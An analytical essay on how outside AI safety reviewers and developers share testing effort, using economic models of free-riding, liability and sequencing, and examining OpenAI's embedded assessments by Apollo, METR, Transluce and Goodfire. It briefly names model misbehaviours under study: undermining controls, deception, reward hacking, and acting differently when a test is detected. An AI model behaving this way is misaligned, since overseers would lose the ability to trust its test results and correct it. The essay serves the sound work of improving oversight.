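Reuel and colleagues also looked at dangerous-capability tests that developers had carried out with METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, but excluded them because they concerned other topics, such as biosecurity. Outside review could more easily replace developers' own effort in these tests. A developer that invites an evaluator in before release knows what the evaluator will test and can plan its own work accordingly, whereas it can't base a release decision on an academic paper that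 appears six months later.

To isolate the effect of outside review, researchers would have to vary it independently of the developer's other reasons for testing. A developer and its evaluators could list twenty areas of risk, choose ten at random for outside testing, and tell the internal teams before they plan their own work. If the teams then spent fewer hours on those ten areas than on the others, they would be responding to the outside review. The researchers would also need the teams' total hours from before the experiment, to tell whether the teams had cut their testing or moved it to the other ten areas. Moving it would be a sensible division of the work and could increase coverage.

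### What outsiders can't find out alone

The same data show that outsiders' work often depends on the developer's own work. Reuel and colleagues found no outside results on labour, because only the developer and its contractors know whom they hired and on what terms. Only 8% of the release reports included anything about labour.

Outsiders' results are also less detailed on costs than on behaviour. For Google, Anthropic and Alibaba, they averaged 1.0 on financial cost and 2.5 or more on sensitive content. Anyone can ask a model offensive questions and record the answers, but estimating what the model cost to build requires figures that the developer rarely publishes.

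Access to a model affects whether outsiders can measure its environmental impact. Outsiders produced 101 results on sensitive content in Anthropic's models but none on their environmental impact, on which Anthropic's own release reports also scored 0. Alibaba disclosed almost nothing about environmental impact either, with an average score of 0.1, yet outsiders produced 18 results that averaged 2.1. Alibaba lets people download its models, so outsiders can run them on their own machines and measure the electricity they use, though not the electricity used to train them. DeepSeek's models are also downloadable but had no outside results on this topic, so access doesn't guarantee that anyone will take the measurements.

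Sometimes even the developer lacks the information. One interviewee said that some companies that rent out computing power won't reveal where a data centre is, and the location affects how much environmental harm its energy use causes.

Disclosure and outside testing are technical complements, because outsiders can do more in an hour when the developer has disclosed more. That doesn't make them strategic complements, which would require developers to disclose more because outsiders were testing their models. This may have happened in a few cases. For example, OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report, and fairness results for the model became available about a year and a half later. Outside criticism may have prompted OpenAI to publish them, or the company may not have run the tests until then.

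Outsiders also mostly study popular models, especially American ones, followed by Chinese ones, rather than the models whose developers test least. If a little-known developer stops testing for bias, outsiders are therefore unlikely to do it instead.

### A model in which the total never falls

Economic models can show how outside review could replace developers' own effort. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), a developer supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The developer first pays for some safety training. It then negotiates a fee with each firm, and each firm can add its own safety training. When the model makes a harmful mistake, such as giving a customer bad legal advice, the firm bears the cost. The developer still gains from safety because it can charge more for a safer model.

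The developer's training helps every firm, but it suits each firm's needs less well than the firm's own training would. If the developer collects n units of training data, they are worth only n^ρ units to a firm, where ρ is between 0 and 1. A firm that adds k units of its own has a total of k + n^ρ, and it chooses k to minimise

Ab ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β + λk

The first term is what accidents cost the firm. Ab is the cost when the total is 1, and β determines how quickly more data reduces it. The second term is the cost of the firm's own data, at λ per unit. The firm keeps adding data until its total reaches

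(βAb ÷ λ)^(1/(1+β))

and adds nothing if the developer has already taken it that far. Up to that point, each unit of safety from the developer replaces exactly one unit from each firm.

Suppose Ab is 100 and β and λ are both 1, so each firm wants a total of 10. Suppose also that ρ is one half, data costs the developer 1 per unit too, the developer captures half of the gains when it negotiates fees, and the firms barely compete with one another. The first unit comes free with the basic model.

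| Firms | Developer provides | Each firm adds | Each firm's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 40 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 60 | 11.4 | 0 | 11.4 |

The developer trains more as the number of firms grows, because the same training saves money for all of them. But the firms get a safer product only when the developer's training goes beyond the 10 units the firms would have reached anyway.

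As in Varian's model, replacement mainly affects who does the work and what it costs. With 20 firms, the industry would reach 10 units most cheaply if the developer provided all of them, at a cost of 99. Instead, the developer spends 24 and the firms spend a combined 100. The developer stops early because it keeps only half of what its work saves the firms.

Requiring this developer to provide 8 units instead of 5 wouldn't make the product safer, because each firm would cut its contribution from 5 to 2. Total spending would fall, though, from 124 to 103. A rule requiring 12 units would make the product safer, unless the expense drove the developer out of the market. Tsoy proves that such rules never reduce total safety as long as the developer stays.

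### A model in which weak rules backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) reach a more worrying result in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In the simplest version of their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model and one specialist adapts it for a particular use. The two first agree how to share the revenue. The developer then chooses how safe to make the AI model, and after that the specialist can make it safer.

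Suppose the developer and the specialist share the revenue equally, each extra unit of safety brings in 1 unit of revenue, and each party's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The specialist earns 0.5 per extra unit of safety, and its marginal cost is twice the amount it has already added. It therefore stops at 0.25, however much the developer adds. The developer also adds 0.25, so the product's total safety is 0.5.

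Now suppose a regulator sets a minimum for the finished product and holds only the specialist responsible for meeting it.

| Minimum | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

With a legal minimum of 0.40, the developer can do nothing and leave the specialist to reach it. The developer's revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it saves 0.0625 in costs. The specialist's profit falls from 0.1875 to 0.04, which is still better than abandoning the product. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than no rule at all. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, some minimum will make the product less safe however the two parties divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

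Regulating both parties can reverse the result. If the developer has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product a level of 1, safety doubles and each party's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Without the rule, each party wants the other to do more but can't rely on a promise to do so. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

A minimum doesn't backfire this way in Tsoy's model. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' quadratic costs and their lack of detail about competition and bargaining, but the specialist's behaviour suggests a more specific reason. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever the developer does, so a developer that does less ends up with a less safe product to sell. A minimum forces the specialist to make up the shortfall, so the developer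 does less. In Tsoy's model, firms make up any shortfall without being required to, and the developer already does less because of this. A minimum below the firms' own target therefore changes nothing.

This follows from opposite assumptions about costs and benefits. In Tsoy's model, each additional unit of safety costs firms the same but benefits them less, so they aim for a fixed total. In Laufer and colleagues' model, each additional unit benefits the specialist equally but costs it more, so it contributes a fixed amount.

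Real customers probably face both rising costs and falling benefits, and would make up part of a shortfall. A minimum slightly below the unregulated level could then backfire, because it would oblige customers to cover the rest. This danger is greatest if the parties set the price beforehand, as Laufer and colleagues assume. In Tsoy's model, the parties negotiate after the developer has finished training, so a developer that has done little gets a lower fee.

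Suppose a financial regulator requires every bank to test an AI model before customers use it. The developer may leave some checks to the banks, since they now have to do them. A hospital group that uses the same model but doesn't have to test it could then receive a worse model than before. Requiring the developer to test the model too would protect against this.

Neither model describes outside review exactly. In both, each party can make the product safer directly, whereas a reviewer that finds a flaw makes nobody safer until the developer fixes it. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and covers only smaller errors that become rarer with more training data. The models are therefore a better guide to how a developer and its customers share routine safety work than to how a developer responds to an outside reviewer such as METR.

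### Would developers have done the work anyway?

A broader argument for replacement is based on how a company sets its budget. Safety work protects its brand and helps it avoid lawsuits and regulation, so a company should spend on safety until another dollar brings the same commercial benefit as a dollar spent on making its models more capable. If outsiders do some of the safety work for free, the company needs to do less of it and can spend the savings elsewhere. On this view, outside safety work achieves almost nothing if the company had a commercial reason to do that work itself.

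The argument applies much less to work on extreme risks that does little for a company's commercial interests, and hardly at all to campaigns for new laws, which change what is in the company's interest. Another exception is that people who care about safety may do a job better than people who only want good scores on a safety test.

Even for commercially useful work, the conclusion holds only if outside effort replaces the company's unit for unit, as in Varian's model when each unit of effort costs the same. The result changes if each unit costs more than the last. If the total cost is half the square of the developer's effort, finding a flaw is worth 10 to the developer, and the miss probability falls as in the earlier examples, the developer supplies about 1.75 units on its own and finds the flaw 83% of the time. One free unit from outside then leads it to cut back by 0.59, and the chance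 of finding the flaw rises to 88%. The cutback offsets more than half of the outside effort, but coverage still improves. The offset was also incomplete among Andreoni's students, who reduced their contributions by about 70% of a compulsory payment.

The budget argument also depends on the developer knowing which dangers its spending would address, since it can't decide to spend less on a danger it hasn't thought of. If an outside tester discovers that a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the developer learns that its own tests are less reliable than it believed, and may have to spend more on them. In that case, outside work raises the value of the developer's own effort instead of replacing it.

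An outside evaluator's independence is even harder for a developer to replace. The developer can repeat the evaluator's tests, but customers or regulators who want to know whether its safety report is accurate still need an outsider to check it, because no amount of internal testing can independently confirm the developer's honesty.

A second version of the argument is about how safety effort changes over time. Visible failures worry companies and governments, which leads to more safety work. As that work reduces visible failures, worry fades and effort falls again. If outsiders quietly prevent a failure, they also remove a warning that would have prompted others to act.

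This is plausible after an incident such as the breach of Hugging Face, which has led to lawsuits and much new attention to safety. But it depends on whether outsiders publish what they find. A developer that repairs a flaw after a confidential report avoids both the harm and the publicity, whereas a published report can worry the public and other developers before anyone is hurt. The thermostat argument is therefore stronger against secrecy than against outside review. It also doesn't hold for a first failure so severe that nobody can respond.

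### Rules that tie one party's duty to another's

Some written commitments explicitly make one party's safety work depend on what others do, and the clearest examples concern rival developers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

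The clause allows OpenAI to do less when a rival does less, which makes the two companies' safeguards strategic complements. As in the earlier pathogen example, this weakest-link reasoning justifies relaxing protection against deliberate misuse better than it justifies relaxing protection against accidents.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If competitors held back, Anthropic would therefore be more likely to pause, so the companies' efforts are again complements. But if each company waits for a lead before it pauses, evenly matched companies could all continue even though each would have preferred that they all stop.

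Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to have independent evaluators test their most capable models in addition to their own testing, so they can't substitute an outside evaluation for the internal one. A developer can do without outside evaluators in two main cases. Either the new model is at least about as safe as a suitable earlier one, or the developer looked for qualified evaluators in good time and failed to appoint any.

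The first exception lets an earlier assessment replace a new review. That saves effort when two models are nearly the same, but it could leave a flaw undiscovered if the developer is wrong about how similar they are. The second exception becomes harder to claim as the supply of qualified evaluators grows. A developer that would rather avoid outside testing therefore benefits from a shortage of evaluators, and training and funding more of them could increase review even if the existing ones worked no harder.

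## Which arrangements keep effort up as reviewers are added?

Whoever brings in several reviewers can decide which questions each one takes, what to pay them for, who is responsible for a missed flaw and who starts first. Each choice can limit free-riding, but each has drawbacks.

### Naming a reviewer

In the volunteer's dilemma, the job sometimes goes undone because nobody knows whose it is. The simplest remedy is to name someone.

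Engineers at Meta normally need a colleague to review a code change before it goes live. They can ask either a particular person or a whole team, any member of which may do the review. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, suspected that team members were leaving these team requests to one another. They ran a randomised trial at Meta covering about 12,500 code authors, in which software assigned a suitable person by name when the author had asked only a team, and reviews happened much sooner.

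This is good evidence that naming a person speeds up a review, but the review may not be careful, since someone who wants a task off their list may approve the change after a quick look. Naming people also tends to give more work to those who know the code best. In a separate trial, Meta steered requests away from its busiest reviewers, with mixed results.

Assigning a reviewer determines who does the work but not how hard they try. In the earlier total-effort example, the bank would search until it had a 90% chance of finding the flaw, while the hospital group would stop at 80%. If the developer names the hospital group and the bank does not search, the flaw is less likely to be found than if the developer had named nobody.

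Giving each reviewer a separate area also leaves each area dependent on one reviewer's method. Suppose four reviewers take one area each, and each has a one-in-ten chance of choosing a method that proves useless. There is then a 34% chance that at least one area gets no effective review. Putting two reviewers with unrelated methods on every area cuts this to 4%, but doubles the work.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

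OpenAI's embedded assessments, announced on 16 November 2026, are an example of assignment in AI review. All four assessors work with the company's internal systems, but each has its own task. The table combines OpenAI's descriptions with the assessors' own, and its last column is a judgement based on them.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication | Possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Agreed models and periods, including training data and unreleased versions; staff chosen by OpenAI | Two reports, with confidential evidence redacted if OpenAI asks | METR on training and monitoring, Transluce on tests |
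| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a second assessment, agreed only provisionally, of its monitoring | Saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Apollo on both tasks |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance | Conclusions for both OpenAI and the public | Apollo on tests |
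| Goodfire | Analysing models' internal workings to monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, without further detail | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some lessons made public | Apollo and METR on training |

Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, and reward hacking is earning the reward without doing what the developer intended.

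The reviewers' tasks overlap less than they may appear to in the table. Apollo and METR could both catch a model misbehaving during training, but METR will examine one training run, and Apollo's work covers only the models and periods it has agreed on with OpenAI. If the two look at different models, neither can catch what the other misses. Only Transluce is assigned to judge OpenAI's own alignment tests, and it has six weeks on site to do so, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

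The four assessors' tasks also leave gaps. OpenAI says this first phase concentrates on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, so none of the four is there to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Other evaluators may cover that, and OpenAI's announcement, as reported by ITPro, says some investigations don't need people on site. But a list of four respected assessors could lead outsiders to think the review is broader than it is.

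Critics object mainly to the limits on access. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

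Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach, until OpenAI fired him. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". This is an objection to assigning reviewers specific tasks at all. An employee who notices something odd in another team's project can ask about it, but an assessor with a fixed task may not have the permission or the time.

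Most of the limits appear in the assessors' and OpenAI's own announcements, so they can be established without relying on critics who may be biased. Korbak has a grievance against OpenAI. Mother Jones published some of the sharpest criticism, and its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. METR wanted access to code and infrastructure close to what an employee studying the same questions would have. It didn't get that, but it secured the right to set its own priorities within the training run, which leaves it some room to follow up on surprises.

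In September, Apollo Research called for employee-equivalent access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), because tests on the finished model could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Under the terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

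According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or exposes intellectual property, but it may not withhold information just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI chooses them. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That requirement would discourage an employee who wanted to report something managers would prefer not to disclose.

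Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Researchers at Nightingale still think the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

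OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise. Both judgements seem fair. The programme's main strength for coverage is that it lets outsiders see evidence that no number of reviewers could have found in the released product.

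### Rewarding each reviewer's own finds

Assignment also makes it easier to see who did what. If a flaw turns up later in Apollo's area, people will ask why Apollo missed it. When several reviewers produce a joint result, none of them faces that question alone.

Bengt Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed why paying for a joint result works badly. Each member of a team chooses an effort that nobody else can observe, and together they produce something worth y. A rule divides all of y among them, with member i receiving sᵢ(y).

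More effort from a member is worthwhile for the group as long as it raises y by more than it costs. But the member receives only a fraction of the increase, sᵢ′, which is the slope of that member's share, and so makes the right choice for the group only if sᵢ′ is 1. Because the shares add up to y, the slopes must add up to 1, so they cannot all be 1 when there are two or more members. However the team divides the proceeds, somebody works less than would be best for the group.

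Suppose a sponsor pays a team of four evaluators $1,000 for each distinct flaw they find, and they split the money equally. Each evaluator gets $250 per flaw, so it stops searching when finding the next one would cost it more than $250, even though the sponsor would pay up to $1,000. In a team of ten, each would stop at $100.

Holmström's remedy is to let an outsider keep the money when the team falls short of a target. The sponsor could pay the full fee if the team finds at least 40 flaws and nothing if it finds 39. Anyone who reduced their effort would then risk losing their entire share. But nobody knows how many flaws a new model has, so the target might be trivial or impossible. And if the developer both pays for the review and rules on which flaws are valid, it could save the whole fee by rejecting one report from a team that had just reached the target.

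Having reviewers submit separate lists of findings avoids much of the free-riding, because the sponsor can then reward each reviewer individually. In Cymek's experiments on shared monitoring, individual feedback kept effort up, which suggests that rewarding reviewers individually would help.

Paying reviewers only for flaws that nobody else found would match each reviewer's reward to the coverage it adds. If two reviewers search independently and each finds 30% of the flaws, there is a 70% chance that a flaw found by one was missed by the other, so only 70% of each reviewer's finds add to coverage. A bounty for whoever reports first also pays each reviewer for about half of the shared finds. It therefore rewards about 85% of each reviewer's finds, which encourages slightly more searching than the extra coverage is worth.

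Under that rule, a reviewer's income would depend on lists it can't see, and two reviewers could agree not to report each other's finds. Both might also skip an obvious flaw because each expected the other to report it, in which case neither would be paid for it. A sponsor could reduce these risks by paying a fixed fee for a full list, duplicates included, and a smaller bonus for unique finds. The sponsor could also use the full lists to estimate by capture–recapture how many flaws remain.

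Paying reviewers for each flaw they find also rewards only what is easy to count. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for the measurable part of a job draw effort away from the rest. An evaluator that spends a month establishing that a model is unlikely to deceive its users may have no flaws to report, but that work is more valuable than finding ten trivial jailbreaks.

OpenAI says that its payments to assessors don't depend on the results, so assessors earn nothing extra for finding more. This protects their honesty, but their motive for working hard has to come from their mission and their reputation, which depends on what they can publish. Apollo's right to explain the conditions of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", matters because the contents of its report will depend partly on OpenAI. If the report contains little, readers need to know whether Apollo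 looked carelessly or OpenAI withheld evidence.

### Making someone liable for a missed flaw

Rewarding a reviewer can make it take account of other people's benefits, and so can making it pay for their losses. Varian showed that the right rule depends on how reviewers' efforts combine.

Under total effort, it is enough to fine one party. Suppose party 1 can prevent failure most cheaply, and it must pay a fine equal to the other party's loss, v₂, whenever the flaw goes unfound. It then chooses its effort to maximise

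v₁P − v₂(1 − P) − c₁x₁ = (v₁ + v₂)P − v₂ − c₁x₁

The fine makes success, which has probability P, worth v₁ + v₂ to party 1. This is also its total value to the two parties, so party 1 chooses the effort that is best for the pair. The constant −v₂ term lowers party 1's payoff but doesn't affect its choice.

In the earlier example, finding the flaw is worth 10 to the bank and 5 to the hospital group, and the bank does all the work at a cost of 1 per unit even if the hospital group could do it for 0.6. Facing a fine of 10, the hospital group searches until the chance of success reaches 96%, and the bank has no reason to add anything. The pair's combined benefit after costs rises from 11.2 to 12.5, counting the fine as a transfer. Fining the bank as well would not increase it further.

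The hospital group's own expected payoff, however, falls from 4.5 to about 2.5. Unlike a customer, who can't easily avoid such a rule, a volunteer can stop reviewing. For most flaws in an AI model, the developer is the obvious party to hold liable, because it has the best access and is often the only one that can make the repair. Liability is a weaker incentive if the possible damage exceeds what the developer could pay, since a company can't lose more than it has.

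In the weakest-link case, making one party liable can make matters worse. The table compares four rules for the same two firms, where each unit of effort costs 1. The pair does best when each firm puts in about 2 units.

| Rule | Most the bank would do | Most the hospital group would do | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 2.3 | 1.6 | Equal efforts, anywhere from 0 to 1.6 |
| Bank compensates the hospital group for any failure | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
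| Each firm pays a fine equal to the other's loss | 2.7 | 2.7 | Equal efforts, anywhere from 0 to 2.7 |
| The same fine, but only for a firm that did less than 2 units | 2.3 | 2 | 2 each |

Once the bank covers the hospital group's losses, the hospital group has nothing to gain from being careful, and the bank can't make up for that lack of care. Fining both firms makes them willing to do enough, but both could still do nothing or too much.

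The last rule is a negligence standard, under which a party pays only if it took less than the required care. With these numbers, each firm does best by meeting the standard whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other. Varian concluded that a weakest-link system generally needs this kind of rule.

A court or regulator needs more information to apply a negligence standard than to set a fine. For a fine, it needs to know how much harm the failure caused. For a negligence standard, it needs to know how much care is enough and whether the firm took that much. AI review has no settled standard for how much care is enough, and logged hours are a poor measure of the care taken, as shown by the students who searched circuit boards after a robot had checked them.

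A standard could also protect reviewers who meet it. If a small non-profit had to pay for every disaster it failed to foresee, it would be unwise to review anything. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established good practice.

### Letting one party go first

In most of the models so far, the parties choose their efforts at the same time. If one party commits first and the other sees its choice, the result changes, in opposite directions for the total-effort and weakest-link models. This table gives the chance of success for the bank and the hospital group when each unit of effort again costs each of them 1.

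| Who commits first | Total effort | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% | Anywhere from 0% to 80% |
| The bank | 80% | 80% |
| The hospital group | 90% | 80% |

When success depends on total effort, the bank can go first, do nothing, and leave the hospital group to search until the chance of success reaches 80%. That gives the bank a payoff of 8, compared with 6.7 if it does the work itself. The hospital group gains nothing by going first, because the bank would do all the work anyway. Varian found that acting in sequence never raises total effort in this model and sometimes lowers it. If success were worth 3 or less to the hospital group, the bank would still do the search itself, because the hospital group would search too little.

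Under weakest link, the first party can choose an effort knowing that the other will match it. Both firms prefer an 80% chance to any lower equilibrium, so the first to move chooses the effort that produces it. Moving in sequence would have helped the large groups in laboratory experiments that fell to the lowest effort because the players doubted one another. However, every later party must still follow, and one careless firm is enough to spoil the result.

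The party with the most at stake shouldn't be able to go first and commit to doing little. A developer usually can't make that commitment convincingly, because it can run more tests at any time before release, whereas an outside evaluator can't run more once its access ends. If outsiders finish first and the developer then fills the gaps, the total-effort model predicts no loss from working in sequence. The danger is greater if a developer sets a release date, publishes a thin safety report and leaves too little time for anyone to do more.

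Publishing results early could also lead the next reviewer to repeat the first one's mistakes, as in the nurses' primed checks. To avoid needless repetition and stay independent, reviewers could announce which areas they will examine but exchange findings only after each has finished its own review. The announcements would have to be honest and specific, since "we are testing for deception" could mean asking ten questions or ten thousand.

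The case for early publication is stronger for safeguards against a danger that reaches everyone, such as instructions for making a pathogen. A developer has less reason to fear that its own safeguards will be wasted if it can see a rival's and believes they work. Outside confirmation that one developer's safeguards work may therefore encourage others to strengthen theirs, even if the reviewer finds no new flaw.

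### When a second reviewer is worth the cost

Assigning questions to reviewers, holding reviewers liable, and having them review in sequence can each leave one reviewer responsible for a question. Sometimes it is better to deliberately pay for a second reviewer.

If two independent reviewers would each find 30% of the flaws alone, the second adds up to 21 percentage points, and is worth hiring if finding those extra flaws is worth more than the fee. Free-riding would cancel this gain only if it cut each reviewer's success rate by almost half. If each would find 90% alone, a cut of about a quarter would be enough. Adding a second reviewer is therefore most useful on hard questions, where a single reviewer misses most of the flaws.

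Whether another reviewer helps depends on motives as well as success rates. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Michael Ting (2003) modelled a politician who decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies choose their own effort and policies, and their aims may differ from the politician's. Ting found that a second agency can help when the aims differ. It helps less if even one agency shares the politician's aims, and free-riding can then make several agencies less effective than one. A politician who can take the task away from the first agency may not need a second.

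For AI, this suggests duplicating the work of reviewers whose independence is in doubt before that of reviewers who already want to find every flaw. A contractor that wants its contract renewed may leave out an embarrassing flaw if it is the only reviewer. If a second reviewer has a 30% chance of finding and reporting the same flaw, silence is a bad bet for the contractor when it would lose more than about 3.3 times as much from exposure as it gains from staying quiet. The second reviewer can then be worth its fee even if it never finds anything new.

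Of OpenAI's four assessors, Goodfire is the one whose work most clearly needs a second opinion. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, as Mowshowitz suggests, but Goodfire still isn't in the position of a disinterested auditor, because its client has considered buying it.

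Ting's alternative to a second agency is the threat of dismissal, which works only if the party making the threat wants flaws found. A government that hired a safety reviewer could dismiss it for missing flaws, but a developer that hires its own reviewer can also dismiss it for finding them.

Having two reviewers answer every question doubles the work, but a sponsor could instead give a second reviewer a random quarter of the questions and not tell the first reviewer which ones. The first reviewer would know that somebody might check any of its answers, but could rarely count on anyone else to cover a question it skipped. The sponsor could also use the repeated questions to see how much the two reviewers' findings overlap. If they seldom found the same flaws, the sponsor would have good reason to repeat more questions.

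### What the rules ask for

None of the rules for frontier models that emerged in 2026 comes close to requiring this. The White House accord of September refers to an independent external auditor or evaluator, so one is enough. OpenAI has said publicly that its four embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, so it exceeds the minimum number. It is harder to say whether it exceeds the minimum for independence, because OpenAI approves much of what the assessors can see.

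State law has focused on disclosure and on who may act as an auditor. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new frontier model's catastrophic risks. A developer can comply by reporting that none were involved. The state's new framework for independent verifiers and its registry of auditors could make it easier to find a qualified reviewer, but a registry doesn't by itself require anyone to hire one. There is also no equivalent for AI models of France's joint-audit rule, which requires two auditors.

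Brundage and colleagues propose much stricter rules on independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to developers, and people moving between auditors and developers, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient auditor. A non-profit body with government-approved standards would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

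They also suggest that auditors form consortia when no single organisation has all the expertise an audit needs. That could close gaps such as the one between OpenAI's alignment assessors and specialists in biological weapons. But a consortium that signs one report and shares one fee is the kind of team Holmström described, in which each member puts in its own effort but receives only part of the resulting benefit. The consortium would do better to publish who examined each area, with what access and for how long, and which member found each flaw.
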